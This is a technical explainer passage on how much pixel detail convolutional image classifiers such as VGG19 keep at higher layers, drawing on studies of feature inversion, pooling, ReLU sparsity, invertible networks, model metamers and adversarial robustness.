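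Shu argues that the method isn't simply copying its source, partly because activations of zero always produce an output of zero. That would also happen if the activations only scaled a picture whose content came from the derivatives. He also finds that the activations have other effects, as different channels give different pictures. Shu uses the second method to show what a chosen feature responds to in a known image, not to rebuild the input from compressed features, so having the image available is no flaw. He also warns that comparing it with an ordinary search is not like for like.

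Nobody has published the same swap for the method that scored 41.7, so exactly how much it depends on the derivatives is unknown. The trained decoder and the search with total variation use only the activations, but neither score shows exactly how much of the image those activations hold. The search used the penalty weights and schedule that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for AlexNet in their original paper. The decoder's score also reflects what it learned about photographs in training.

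Even the ranking of methods can depend on the image size at which they are scored. In a test on another dataset, CIFAR-100, Shu enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels across before inverting them with a ResNet-18. The trained decoder beat his own method by 60 to 33 at the larger size, but his method won by 44 to 28 when he shrank the same outputs back to 32 pixels.

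## Why does detail survive pooling and large receptive fields, and where is it lost?

A unit in VGG19's conv4_3 reduces a window of 100 by 100 pixels to one number, which cannot describe all 10,000 pixels. But neighbouring windows are only 8 pixels apart, so they overlap almost completely, and each of the 512 channels weights the pixels in a window differently. A pixel near the middle of the image lies inside the windows of about 156 grid positions and can affect about 80,000 units. The layer keeps that pixel's value if these units together determine it.

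### Overlapping windows

Suppose a row of pixels has a border of zeros, and each unit in a layer adds up 100 neighbouring pixels, with one unit per pixel. The first window contains the first pixel and 99 zeros, so its sum is that pixel's value. The second window also includes the second pixel, so subtracting the first sum from the second gives the second pixel's value, and so on along the row. From the 101st window onwards, one pixel leaves as another enters, but we already know the value of the one that leaves. The sums together therefore determine every pixel exactly, although a single sum doesn't show the detail within its window.

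This kind of recovery is sensitive to small errors. If the average pixel value is 100, a full window sums to about 10,000, and a 1 percent error in that sum is as large as a typical pixel value. When wide windows all apply the same smooth weighting, fine detail survives in principle but has very little effect on the activations.

VGG19 can retain more detail because its channels use different weights. Each grid position in conv4_3 corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values, and has 512 units that add and subtract different parts of the receptive field. If those units respond differently enough, they can determine all 192 values. In conv5 each position corresponds to 768 colour values but still has only 512 units, so this argument fails without assumptions about the image.

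### Wide receptive fields in the brain

Neuroscientists had already studied a version of this problem. Neurons in higher visual areas respond to larger parts of the visual field, which seems to imply that they locate objects less precisely. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999) analysed in *Neuronal Tuning* how the range of stimuli each neuron responds to affects the accuracy of a population. They measured accuracy by Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the stimulus causes a large change in the responses relative to their noise.

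Their rule follows from two opposing effects. Suppose the stimulus has D dimensions and each neuron responds over a region of width σ. Widening the regions means that more neurons respond to any one stimulus, in proportion to σᴰ. But each neuron's response then changes more gradually, so the information it provides falls in proportion to 1/σ². The total is therefore proportional to

σᴰ × 1/σ² = σᴰ⁻²

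In one dimension, doubling the width of the regions halves the information. A position in a flat image has two dimensions, so the width makes no difference. With three or more dimensions, wider regions give more information.

The rule assumes that the neurons cover the stimulus space evenly and that the space has no edges. According to *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, a later analysis, narrow tuning is better in one and two dimensions when the space is finite. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, argue that whether narrow or wide tuning is better depends on how the noise in different neurons is related.

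Majima, Sukhanov and colleagues (2017), in *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas*, tested the idea on brain scans. Five people watched a chequered ball move around a square field while a scanner recorded activity in six visual areas. The researchers estimated a receptive field for each voxel, a cube of tissue 3 millimetres across, and used these fields to predict where the ball was. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the true position:

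| Visual area | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (lowest) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| V2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| V3 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| V4 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Lateral occipital complex | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Fusiform face area | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The voxels in higher areas had larger receptive fields, but horizontal accuracy didn't differ significantly between areas. With five people, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Vertical accuracy did fall in the two highest areas. Majima and colleagues suggest that it fell because the centres of the receptive fields there lay within a narrow vertical band, so the population covered the visual field unevenly. Matching the number of voxels across areas didn't change the pattern.

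Onoo and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that higher levels with large receptive fields can retain fine-grained information. The studies support this for the position of one object, which takes two numbers to describe, whereas a photograph has 150,528. Separating neighbouring pixels is also much harder than locating a ball.

Suppose all the units have smooth, bell-shaped receptive fields about 50 pixels wide. Moving a dot by one pixel changes a typical response by roughly 1/50, or 2 percent. If two dots start at the same place and move one pixel in opposite directions, most units respond slightly more to one and slightly less to the other. The changes nearly cancel, leaving about (1/50)², or 0.04 percent. Together, these units could locate an object well but encode almost no texture. Pixel detail in VGG19 must therefore depend on the varied weights inside its receptive fields, not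 only on their overlap.

### Redundancy and noise

Having more units than pixel values also reduces the effect of noise on the recovered image. Suppose two units both output the value of one pixel, 10, and noise changes their outputs to 13 and 9. No pixel value can produce two different outputs, so the search returns the closest match, 11. The errors of +3 and −1 are the sum of a shared part, +1 for both units, and an opposing part, +2 and −2. Only the shared part changes the recovered pixel, while the opposing part remains as a feature error that no image can remove.

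A full layer works in a similar way. The activations that images can produce form a surface inside the much larger space of all possible activations, and random noise mostly points off that surface. If a layer has N units and the image has n values, only about n/N of the noise variance lies along the surface, where it can turn the image into a different one. In conv1_1 the fraction is about 1/21.

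Onoo and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of 100 neurons that encode one number between 0 and 1. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different value, and its response falls off in a bell shape on either side. As the number varies, the 100 responses trace out a curve. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the responses and then looked for the closest point on the curve. They could recover the original number from noisy responses in a broad region around the curve.

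In the vision models tested, layers with more units also tended to tolerate more noise, although the relationship weakened in the higher layers. Redundancy can't fully explain the tolerance in those layers, because from the fourth pooling onwards VGG19 has fewer units than the image has values. Any averaging there has to rely on the similarities among photographs.

### A three-pixel example

Noise tolerance matters only if the layer maps different images to different activations. In a very small layer, ReLU and max-pooling can remove information from each channel and still leave enough to identify the image.

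The image is a row of three pixels, (3, 5, 4). Each filter reads the two adjacent pairs, (3, 5) and (5, 4). A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, and max-pooling keeps the larger of the two:

| Filter | Output for (3, 5) | Output for (5, 4) | After ReLU | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel minus second | −2 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Second pixel minus first | 2 | −1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
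| Sum | 8 | 9 | 8 and 9 | 9 |

Only two images fit the pooled activations of 1, 2 and 9. The two difference filters show that brightness falls by 1 across one pair of pixels and rises by 2 across the other, but pooling has discarded the order of the two changes. If the rise comes first, the pixels are a, a + 2 and a + 1. The larger sum is then 2a + 3, which equals 9 when a is 3, so the image is the original, (3, 5, 4). If the fall comes first, the pixels are a, a − 1 and a + 1. The larger sum is then 2a, so a is 4.5 and the image is (4.5, 3.5, 5.5).

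These are the only two preimages, and they look quite different, since the middle pixel is brightest in one and darkest in the other. A fourth filter that outputs the first pixel of each pair distinguishes them. It gives 3 and 5 for the original, which pool to 5, and 4.5 and 3.5 for the alternative, which pool to 4.5. Only the original fits all four activations, so the order of the rise and the fall can be recovered even though no channel records a position.

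The same four filters fail on other images. They give 0, 3, 7 and 2 for (1, 2, 5), but also for (0, 2, 5) and (2, 2, 5). The first pixel never contributes to a winning value, so it can change without affecting the output. Adding a filter that computes 10 minus the first pixel would fix this, because a darker first pixel would then produce a larger output.

Adding filters cannot separate (3, 5, 3) from (5, 3, 5), because both contain the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) and pooling ignores their order. Similarly, VGG19 cannot distinguish stripes that alternate from one column of pixels to the next from the same stripes shifted sideways by one pixel. The shift swaps the values inside each 2-by-2 pooling block without changing the largest, so the first pooling layer gives identical activations away from the image's borders. No inversion method could recover this pixel-level detail, though photographs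 rarely contain such a regular pattern over a large area.

### What ReLU removes

A ReLU removes the size of every negative value, but another unit may still carry it. When two filters have opposite weights, the output of one is positive whenever the other's is negative, so subtracting one rectified output from the other restores the signed value. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that a layer made up entirely of such pairs can allow perfect reconstruction. They note that trained filters tend to come in these pairs.

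Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, show that with n input values and no biases, the smallest ReLU layer that can distinguish every possible input has 2n filters. The filters that are active for an input x output zero for −x, and vice versa. Each of these two groups must determine its input alone, so each needs at least n filters.

Conv1_1 easily meets this requirement, with about 21 filter outputs per input value. Later layers of VGG19 often have only as many outputs as inputs, but they don't necessarily fail. Their inputs have already passed through a ReLU and are never negative, so x and −x cannot both occur. The inputs also come from images, which can produce only a small part of all possible activations.

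ReLUs set a much larger share of values to zero in the upper layers than in the lower ones. Gilbert and colleagues counted the non-zero activations in VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. The share was 49 percent after conv1_1, 13 percent after conv4_3 and 7 percent after conv5_3, where about 93,000 of the 100,352 units output zero. A zero indicates only that the value before the ReLU was not positive.

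If VGG19 behaves similarly, it matters a great deal whether an inversion reads conv5_3 before or after the ReLU. Shirakawa and colleagues appear to have read it before the ReLU, when most of the values would still be negative and the search could use their magnitudes. The next layer receives only the rectified values, so some of the detail in a reconstruction from conv5_3 could come from values that VGG19 immediately discards.

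### What max-pooling removes

Max-pooling removes the three smaller values in each block and the position of the largest. Bruna and colleagues call the pooled value the "what" of a block and the arrangement inside it the "where". They argue that enough overlapping measurements of "what" can determine "where", as the fourth filter does in the three-pixel example.

For random filters, it has been proved that if the input has N values and the layer has at least 4N pooled outputs, the outputs determine the input with probability 1, except that x and −x give the same result. The sign is lost because the max-pooling used in the proof takes the largest absolute value. Larger pooling blocks don't affect whether the input can be recovered, but they do affect how sensitive the recovery is to small errors.

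VGG19 has 5.3 pooled outputs per image value after the first pooling and 2.7 after the second. But the theorem doesn't show what happens at either point, because it covers filters that each span the whole input, whereas VGG19's are small and trained, and it excludes max-pooling after a ReLU. The figure of 4N is also only a sufficient condition, and Bruna and colleagues think it is probably higher than necessary.

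Their experiments needed far fewer outputs when each search started from the training images whose pooled outputs were closest to the target. For handwritten digits described by 100 numbers, 130 pooled outputs were enough for exact recovery. For photograph patches of 256 pixels, 330 outputs gave a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. With the same numbers of outputs, PhaseLift, a standard algorithm that uses no training images, scored 0.48 on the digits and 0.39 on the patches. Knowing what images look like can therefore replace many measurements, which also helps to explain why inversion with strong priors works at higher layers of VGG19.

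#### When pooling removes little

Gilbert and colleagues instead use compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero. They assume that a layer's input is a sum of filter patterns, with at most one pattern active in each pooling block. Pooling then loses little information because it keeps the one value that matters and removes values that should have been zero. Running the filters in reverse gives an approximate reconstruction of the input.

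The size of the error depends on δ, the largest relative change that the filters make to the squared length of such a signal. With a single value of δ for simplicity, the bound is

relative error ≤ 5δ / (1 − δ) × √((1 + δ) / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.05, the error is at most 28 percent. Above about δ = 0.15, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is useless, because a reconstruction of all zeros has an error of 100 percent.

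The theory also assumes random filters, signed values and a single layer, in addition to this sparse input. Trained filters are much more alike than random ones. In VGG-16's conv3_3, the greatest overlap between two filters is 0.52, compared with 0.08 for random filters of the same shape. Even so, Gilbert and colleagues estimate δ at roughly 0.05 or less for real activations in the fifth stage.

The reconstructions were much worse than expected from that figure. Gilbert and colleagues passed the pooled activations of each of the first four stages through one more convolution and pooling and then tried to recover them. With the trained filters, the relative error was between 90 and 105 percent. Random activations of the same overall size would give an error of 141 percent, so the method recovered something, but the bound evidently doesn't describe real layers well. The estimate of δ came from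 a sample of signals and may miss the worst cases, and real activations don't fit the assumed pattern exactly.

### Decoding with and without the pooling positions

A practical way to find out what pooling removes is to restore it when reconstructing the image. Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, trained decoders to reconstruct photographs from VGG-16's activations. Each decoder reverses the network's structure and enlarges the grid wherever VGG-16 pooled it. One version always places a pooled value in the same corner of its block, while the other places it where the original maximum was, using positions recorded when the photograph passed through VGG-16.

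The decoder's reconstructions from the higher layers were blurry with fixed positions, but with the recorded positions it recovered the details of shapes even from the fifth pooling layer. It also reconstructed depth maps, cartoons and screenshots of text reasonably well, although these are unlike its training photographs. On AlexNet, the same approach produced reconstructions from every layer, including fc8, that Zhang and colleagues call "almost visually perfect".

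Zhang and colleagues reconstruct images from the features together with the local positions that max-pooling removes, which Zeiler and Fergus's method also uses. They conclude that the features preserve nearly all the information in the image except those positions. Across VGG-16's five pooling layers, the positions could carry up to 3.1 million bits, two and a half times as many as the image. The 1,000 numbers in AlexNet's fc8 can hardly be the main source of a nearly perfect reconstruction.

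Gilbert and colleagues later ran a test that helps separate the two sources. They used the same kind of decoder at VGG-16's fourth pooling layer, kept the recorded positions and replaced the activations with random numbers. Rough object shapes still appeared, and the image error was 44 percent, compared with 38 percent when the decoder received activations they had reconstructed with the trained filters. The positions alone therefore account for much of the picture.

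The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that pooling positions are valuable to a decoder, but not that the pooled activations at the top contain everything else. The recorded positions come from every stage, so they also carry early-layer information that later convolutions and ReLUs might have removed.

### What the fully connected layers remove

VGG19's fc6 computes 4,096 weighted sums of the 25,088 values that remain after the last pooling. At least 20,992 independent patterns of change in those values cancel out in every sum and leave fc6 unchanged. These patterns are the same for every photograph, whereas the loss in a ReLU or a pooling block depends on which values are negative or largest.

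This matters only to the extent that photographs differ from each other in those patterns. A decoder could still infer some of the missing information from similarities among photographs. But Dosovitskiy and Brox found that image error in AlexNet rose more between the last pooling layer and fc6 than at any later step, which is consistent with a substantial loss at that step.

fc6 combines all the grid positions but can still preserve location, because its weights differ for each position. An object on the left can therefore produce a different pattern from the same object on the right. fc8 loses further information by reducing the 4,096 values in fc7 to 1,000 scores, so fc7 can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting the scores.

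### Measuring the loss one layer at a time

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a layer's output determines that layer's input, instead of trying to recover the original photograph. They tested nine classifiers trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

At each convolutional layer, a linear decoder predicted the patch of the layer's input that the filters read at one position from the layer's output at that position, after the ReLU or other nonlinearity. In the upper part of VGG-16, it predicted 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs from 512 outputs. The decoder was fitted on patches from 40,000 images and tested on another 8,000. Its score, R², is the share of the variance in the input patches that it recovers, with 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average patch.

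Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² fell from close to 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer in VGG-16 and six of the other networks. It fell less in MobileNetV2, to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose to 0.79 at the last layer.

#### Effective compression

The best predictor of R² was a ratio that Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression. It is the number of independent patterns needed to explain 98 percent of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. A layer with 1,000 such patterns and 500 output channels has an effective compression of 2. When the ratio was below 1, recovery was nearly perfect at any depth.

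Four layers in ResNet-50 show why counting inputs and outputs isn't enough. Each of them turns 1,152 inputs into 128 outputs, a ratio of 9, but their scores differ:

| Layer in ResNet-50's second stage | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer receives simpler input, so the same number of channels can capture more of it. For the same reason, a layer with too few units to preserve arbitrary images can still preserve photographs.

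#### Trained and random weights

Most of the loss at a single position comes from the shape of the layer and the complexity of its input, rather than from the classifier learning to throw away irrelevant detail. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random numbers, kept its input the same and fitted a new decoder. If learning caused most of the loss, R² should be much lower with the trained weights, but in VGG-16 it was only 0.029 lower on average. Across 13 models, including some trained on smaller datasets, the average difference ranged from 0.103 lower in AlexNet to 0.039 higher in a ResNet-18.

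The difference in VGG-16 is small because larger effects partly cancel. Giving the random layers the same share of active units as the trained ones lowered R² by 0.068. Giving them the directions of the trained weights (the patterns the filters respond to) raised it by 0.029. Training seems to make the filters better suited to their input but also makes their output sparser.

Training could still have a larger effect on the network as a whole. In this comparison, each random layer received its input from the trained layers below it, which could already have simplified that input. Small differences also depend on the decoder, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat those below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

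#### Why one position says little about the whole layer

The scores don't measure how much a complete layer loses, because the decoder receives the output at only one position. If thirteen complete convolutional layers each lost more than half of their input, very little of a photograph would survive. But overlapping filters also use the same inputs at neighbouring positions. A 3×3 patch affects outputs across a 5×5 area. With 512 channels, that is 12,800 outputs, of which the decoder receives 512.

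A single position can understate how much of the image a layer preserves. Suppose each unit sums nine adjacent pixels with unrelated values. The best guess from one sum is that each pixel equals a ninth of it, which recovers 1/9 of the variance (R² = 0.11). But with a border of zeros, the overlapping sums from all positions together determine every pixel exactly (R² = 1.0), as in the row of 100-pixel windows.

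The low scores in VGG-16's upper layers therefore don't set an upper limit on what those layers keep. A better decoder could also recover more from the same 512 outputs. The scores leave out pooling because Spiridonov and colleagues tested each convolution separately. Their results are more useful for comparing layers and explaining why local recovery is difficult than for determining how much of a photograph remains.

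### Does a classifier need to lose detail?

Good classification doesn't require losing detail, even though the category of a dog doesn't depend on the position of every hair. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed this in *i-RevNet* by building an ImageNet classifier whose input can be recovered exactly from any layer before the final stage.

The network splits its activations into two halves, a and b. At each step, it passes b on unchanged and adds a function of b to a:

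new first half = b, new second half = a + F(b)

F can contain convolutions and ReLUs and doesn't have to be invertible. Suppose a is 3, b is 5 and F(b) is ReLU(b − 1). Then F(5) is 4, and the new halves are b = 5 and a + F(b) = 7. To reverse this, we take b = 5 from the first half, compute F(5) = 4 again and subtract it from 7 to get a = 3. The ReLU loses nothing here because its input is still available. Instead of pooling, the network moves the four values in each 2-by-2 block into four separate channels, which shrinks the grid but keeps every number.

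| Network | Invertible before the final stage? | Error on ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 24.7% | 26 million |
| i-RevNet, larger version | Yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | Yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The larger version matches ResNet-50's accuracy but needs about seven times as many weights. The smaller version has about as many weights as ResNet-50 and makes slightly more errors. Both lose information only at the end, when they average over positions, apply a ReLU and compute the category scores.

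Zhang and colleagues had found a related result in VGG-16. When they continued its training with the added objective of reconstructing the input photograph, its classification error fell from 29.1 to 27.4 percent, so keeping more of the image helped classification, or at least didn't hurt it. Neither experiment shows that the standard VGG19 keeps everything, because it still has the pooling and narrow layers that i-RevNet avoids.

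Jacobsen and colleagues recovered ImageNet photographs from the smaller i-RevNet with a relative error of about three parts in a million. They recovered random noise almost as accurately, so a network can preserve images quite unlike those it was trained on.

But the network responds much more strongly to some changes in the image than to others. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues calculated how strongly each of the 150,528 independent directions of change affects the final activations. The strongest 1,000 account for 80 percent of the total squared effect, and the strongest 10,000 for 97 percent. On average, a change in one of the remaining 140,528 directions moves the activations about 60 times less than an equal change in one of the strongest 1,000.

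They can recover the faint detail because they apply the exact inverse to undisturbed activations. A gradient search would have much more trouble, because it could change the image a lot in the weak directions while barely changing the feature error, even though only the original image matches the activations exactly.

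## How many different images produce the same high-layer activations?

VGG19 lacks i-RevNet's guarantee that only the original image matches the activations exactly. In its fully connected layers, a simple count shows that enormous numbers of images must share the same activations. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with eight bits per colour value takes up 1,204,224 bits, so the number of possible images is 2 to the power of 1,204,224. Software usually stores each activation as a 32-bit number, so fc6's 4,096 activations take up 131,072 bits. Dividing the number of images by the number of possible outputs gives the average number of images per output:

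| Place in VGG19 | Activations | Bits | Images per output, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4_3 | 401,408 | 12,845,056 | No minimum |
| conv5_1 | 100,352 | 3,211,264 | No minimum |
| After the last pooling | 25,088 | 802,816 | At least 2^401,408 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 131,072 | At least 2^1,073,152 |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 32,000 | At least 2^1,172,224 |

Nearly all of these images look like static, because random pixel values almost never form a picture.

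The count gives no minimum number of preimages for conv4_3 or conv5_1, but these layers also have many exact preimages if pixel values can be fractions, as they are during a search. For small enough changes to an image, VGG19 acts as a linear function, because every ReLU stays on or off and every pooling block takes its maximum from the same position. A linear function from 150,528 pixel values to conv5_1's 100,352 activations leaves at least 50,176 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting those activations.

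Conv4_3 has more activations than the image has pixel values, but a ReLU that outputs zero stays at zero when the image changes slightly. Gilbert and colleagues found that only 13 percent of conv4_3's outputs in VGG-16 were above zero. If the share is the same in VGG-19, about 52,000 of its conv4_3 units would be active, which would leave at least 98,000 independent directions in which the image could change slightly without changing the layer's output.

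These changes may be far too small to see. The layers up to conv4_3 contain about 14 million ReLUs, so even a tiny step will probably switch some of them on or off and change which directions are free. The calculation doesn't show how different an exact preimage can look from the photograph, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Exact, approximate and natural preimages

An exact preimage is a different image that produces identical activations at a layer, which proves that the layer has lost whatever distinguishes the two images. An approximate preimage produces nearly the same activations, so a method that can use small differences might still tell the images apart. What a second image shows about the layer also depends on whether it is natural, meaning that a camera could plausibly have taken it.

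| | Natural | Not natural |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The activations can't show which image was the input, and an image prior can only favour the likelier one | A good enough image prior can rule the second image out |
| Approximate match | Only a method sensitive to small differences in the activations can separate the images | Either a good prior or a more sensitive method can separate them |

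### Images that match at one layer

In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made images whose activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph, then tested whether people could recognise them.

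The researchers used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, boat and clock. Each search started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps. They used no image prior, because it would have hidden how much the network alone leaves undetermined about the image. Noise makes many units output zero after a ReLU, which blocks the gradient, so they let the gradient pass freely through the ReLU of the layer they were matching.

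Participants saw an image only if its activations matched the photograph's better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network put it in the same one of 16 categories as the photograph. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked one of 16 icons. Guessing would give about 6 percent correct. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised 89 percent of ordinary photographs.

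Images matched at early layers closely resembled the photographs. People's ability to recognize the images fell with depth and was close to chance at the latest layers of all ten networks in the main experiments, although the networks still labelled the images correctly. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs and lists VGG-19 among the classifiers that Feather and colleagues tested.

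Naming a category is much easier than recovering pixel detail, since people can still recognize a bear in a blurred photo. An image that nobody can name is therefore a poor likeness of the original by almost any standard. For the fully connected layers, this is strong evidence that nearly matching activations don't determine the image. The evidence is weaker for conv4 and conv5, where recognition was declining but had not necessarily fallen to near chance.

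An unrecognisable image might also contain the right picture under fine noise, which a smoothness prior could remove. Feather and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with the two penalties from Mahendran and Vedaldi's first paper. The penalties made the images easier to recognise, though still far harder than photographs, but worsened the match. At the strongest smoothness setting, only two of the 400 images for AlexNet's first layer met the conditions.

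#### The effect of subsampling

Some of the false matches in the middle layers come from subsampling, which shrinks the network's grid. AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time. When only every fourth pixel is read, stripes that repeat every five pixels can give the same values as stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. This confusion between fine and coarse patterns is called aliasing, and smoothing the signal before subsampling reduces it.

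Feather and colleagues built a version of AlexNet with such smoothing. People recognised images from its middle layers much more often, but recognition of images from its final layers improved little. AlexNet's coarse sampling therefore partly explains why its middle-layer images are unrecognisable. VGG19 moves its filters one pixel at a time and halves the grid only at its pooling layers, so its conv4 and conv5 layers may have fewer false matches of this kind.

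### Different content, same scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made images that each look like an ordinary photograph but have the category scores of a different photograph. They used a network related to i-RevNet that is invertible all the way to its final outputs. It classifies using 1,000 of these outputs as category scores and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet is 29.5 percent, close to VGG19's 28.7 percent.

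They took the scores from one photograph and the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. This works as in the two-number example for i-RevNet, where one step turned the inputs 3 and 5 into the outputs 5 and 7. Suppose the classifier uses only the 7. If we replace the output 5 with a 2 and reverse the step, F(2) is 1, so the first input is 7 − 1 = 6 and the second is 2. These inputs get the same score as 3 and 5.

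With real photographs, the resulting image had exactly the first photograph's 1,000 scores but looked like the second, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. The researchers found the same weakness in ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier. Since they couldn't run it backwards, they started from various images and adjusted the pixels over 3,000 steps until the scores approximately matched.

Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance: the scores stay the same even when the content that should determine the category changes. They trace it to the standard training objective, which rewards a correct label but doesn't require the network to use all the evidence for it. In their test on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the ignored outputs contained enough information to identify the digit. A second classifier given only those outputs had an error rate of 0.34 percent, compared with 0.39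 percent for the original scores.

For VGG19, these results apply only to fc8, the layer of category scores. Two different images with identical scores can still have different activations at every earlier layer, and in the invertible network they always do. The experiment is therefore not evidence that conv4 or conv5 loses information about the image.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Dosovitskiy and Brox, who recovered colour and rough position from AlexNet's fc8, but their decoder relied on the way scores and appearance go together in real photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately constructed images in which they don't. Ordinary photographs of birds can't often have the scores of a dog, because the classifier is right 70 percent of the time. The constructed images look natural, but they probably contain faint patterns that ordinary photographs lack.

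### Networks trained to resist small changes

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the 2,048 activations in the layer just before the category scores in ResNet-50. They adjusted one photograph until its activations nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The adjusted image still looked almost exactly like the first photograph.

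Images that look different can produce the same high-layer activations when a network responds strongly to patterns that people hardly notice. Suppose an activation equals v + 50f, where v is the strength of a visible outline and f is the strength of a faint texture. To raise the activation by 10, gradient descent changes v and f in proportion to their weights, so v rises by about 0.004 and f by about 0.2. The activation reaches its target value, but the picture looks the same as before.

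**Adversarial training** makes a network less sensitive to such patterns. At each step, it looks for the small change to a training image that does the most harm, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. The weights θ minimise

E [ max L_θ(x + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over all changes δ of size ε or less

where L is the classification error, x is the image and y is its label. If this training reduced the weight of 50 in the example to 0.1, raising the activation by 10 would require v to rise by 9.9. The search would have to draw the outline.

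Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment on adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with no image prior. The adjusted images now resembled the second photograph in their main features, whichever image the search started from, including noise. The search also worked when the targets were structured random patterns or photographs of categories the networks had not been trained on.

The researchers then limited how far the search could move from its starting image. The search could match the target's activations without moving far when it used the standard network, but with the adversarially trained network it couldn't match them closely until the limit was much larger than the image changes used in training.

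Both versions of ResNet-50 have the same layers and the same number of activations (2,048), so the difference must come from their weights. A small layer after a lot of pooling can therefore hold enough information for a plain search to recover a recognisable picture, and the earlier layers of the same network must hold at least as much. The size and depth of conv5 and fc6 don't by themselves guarantee a bad picture, though this result doesn't show what standard VGG19 keeps. It also doesn't show that pixel detail survives in the robust network, since the recovered pictures matched only in their main features.

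Other studies broadly support the finding. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues found in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) that a simple trained generator also reconstructs images better from adversarially trained networks than from standard ones. Feather and colleagues confirmed the advantage with human observers, who found the matched images more recognisable for all five of the adversarially trained networks first tested than for the standard versions. Training on random changes of the same size didn't help. People still recognised the late-layer images less well than photographs.

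A network can resist small changes to an image without preserving the whole image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that adversarial training can make classifiers more likely than standard ones to keep their answer when a small change alters the true category. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how robust a network was and how recognisable its matched images were.

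### Telling lost information from a failed search

A reconstruction that differs from the original image is evidence of lost information only if its feature error is low, because a high error means the search failed. How low the error must be depends on how much activations vary between photographs, so Feather and colleagues compared each match with random pairs of images. The correlations between target and matched activations were generally close to 1, and the small differences in match quality didn't predict which images people could recognise. Poor searches therefore probably don't explain their results.

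The test in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, which ran the search from three starting points, is less clear-cut. Shu's recovered images matched ResNet-18's deepest activations with a cosine similarity of 0.958, but their pixels had little in common with the photograph or with each other. Each search ran for 2,000 steps, with jitter and penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

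A similarity of 0.958 still leaves a feature error of 2 × (1 − 0.958), or about 8 percent, if the two sets of activations have the same overall size. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from AlexNet's fc8 had similar errors, and Dosovitskiy and Brox later recovered colour and position from that layer, so the remaining 8 percent could contain detail here too. Activations read after a ReLU are also never negative, so even two unrelated photographs have a similarity above zero, and a higher baseline makes 0.958 less impressive.

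Shu's result shows that very different images can come fairly close to the same activations, and that an ordinary search will stop at them. It doesn't show that they match as well as the photograph, which would score 1. The penalties may also have kept the search from finding closer matches.

The last stage of ResNet-18 has 25,088 activations, the same number as VGG19's final pooling layer, so the result is most relevant to that pooling layer and the fully connected layers above it. Conv5_1 has four times as many activations and conv4_3 has 16 times as many, so they constrain the image more tightly. When Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated their searches at VGG-16's conv5_2, the images differed in details such as leg positions but still showed the same subject.

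### Among all images or among photographs?

Most of these false matches are not natural images, which limits what they show about recovering photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that a classifier is essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train it. For example, training does not determine how it should respond to static. They also note that the faint patterns used to fool classifiers are very unlikely to occur in natural images. A layer could therefore give every photograph its own activations, even though many unnatural images also produce the same ones.

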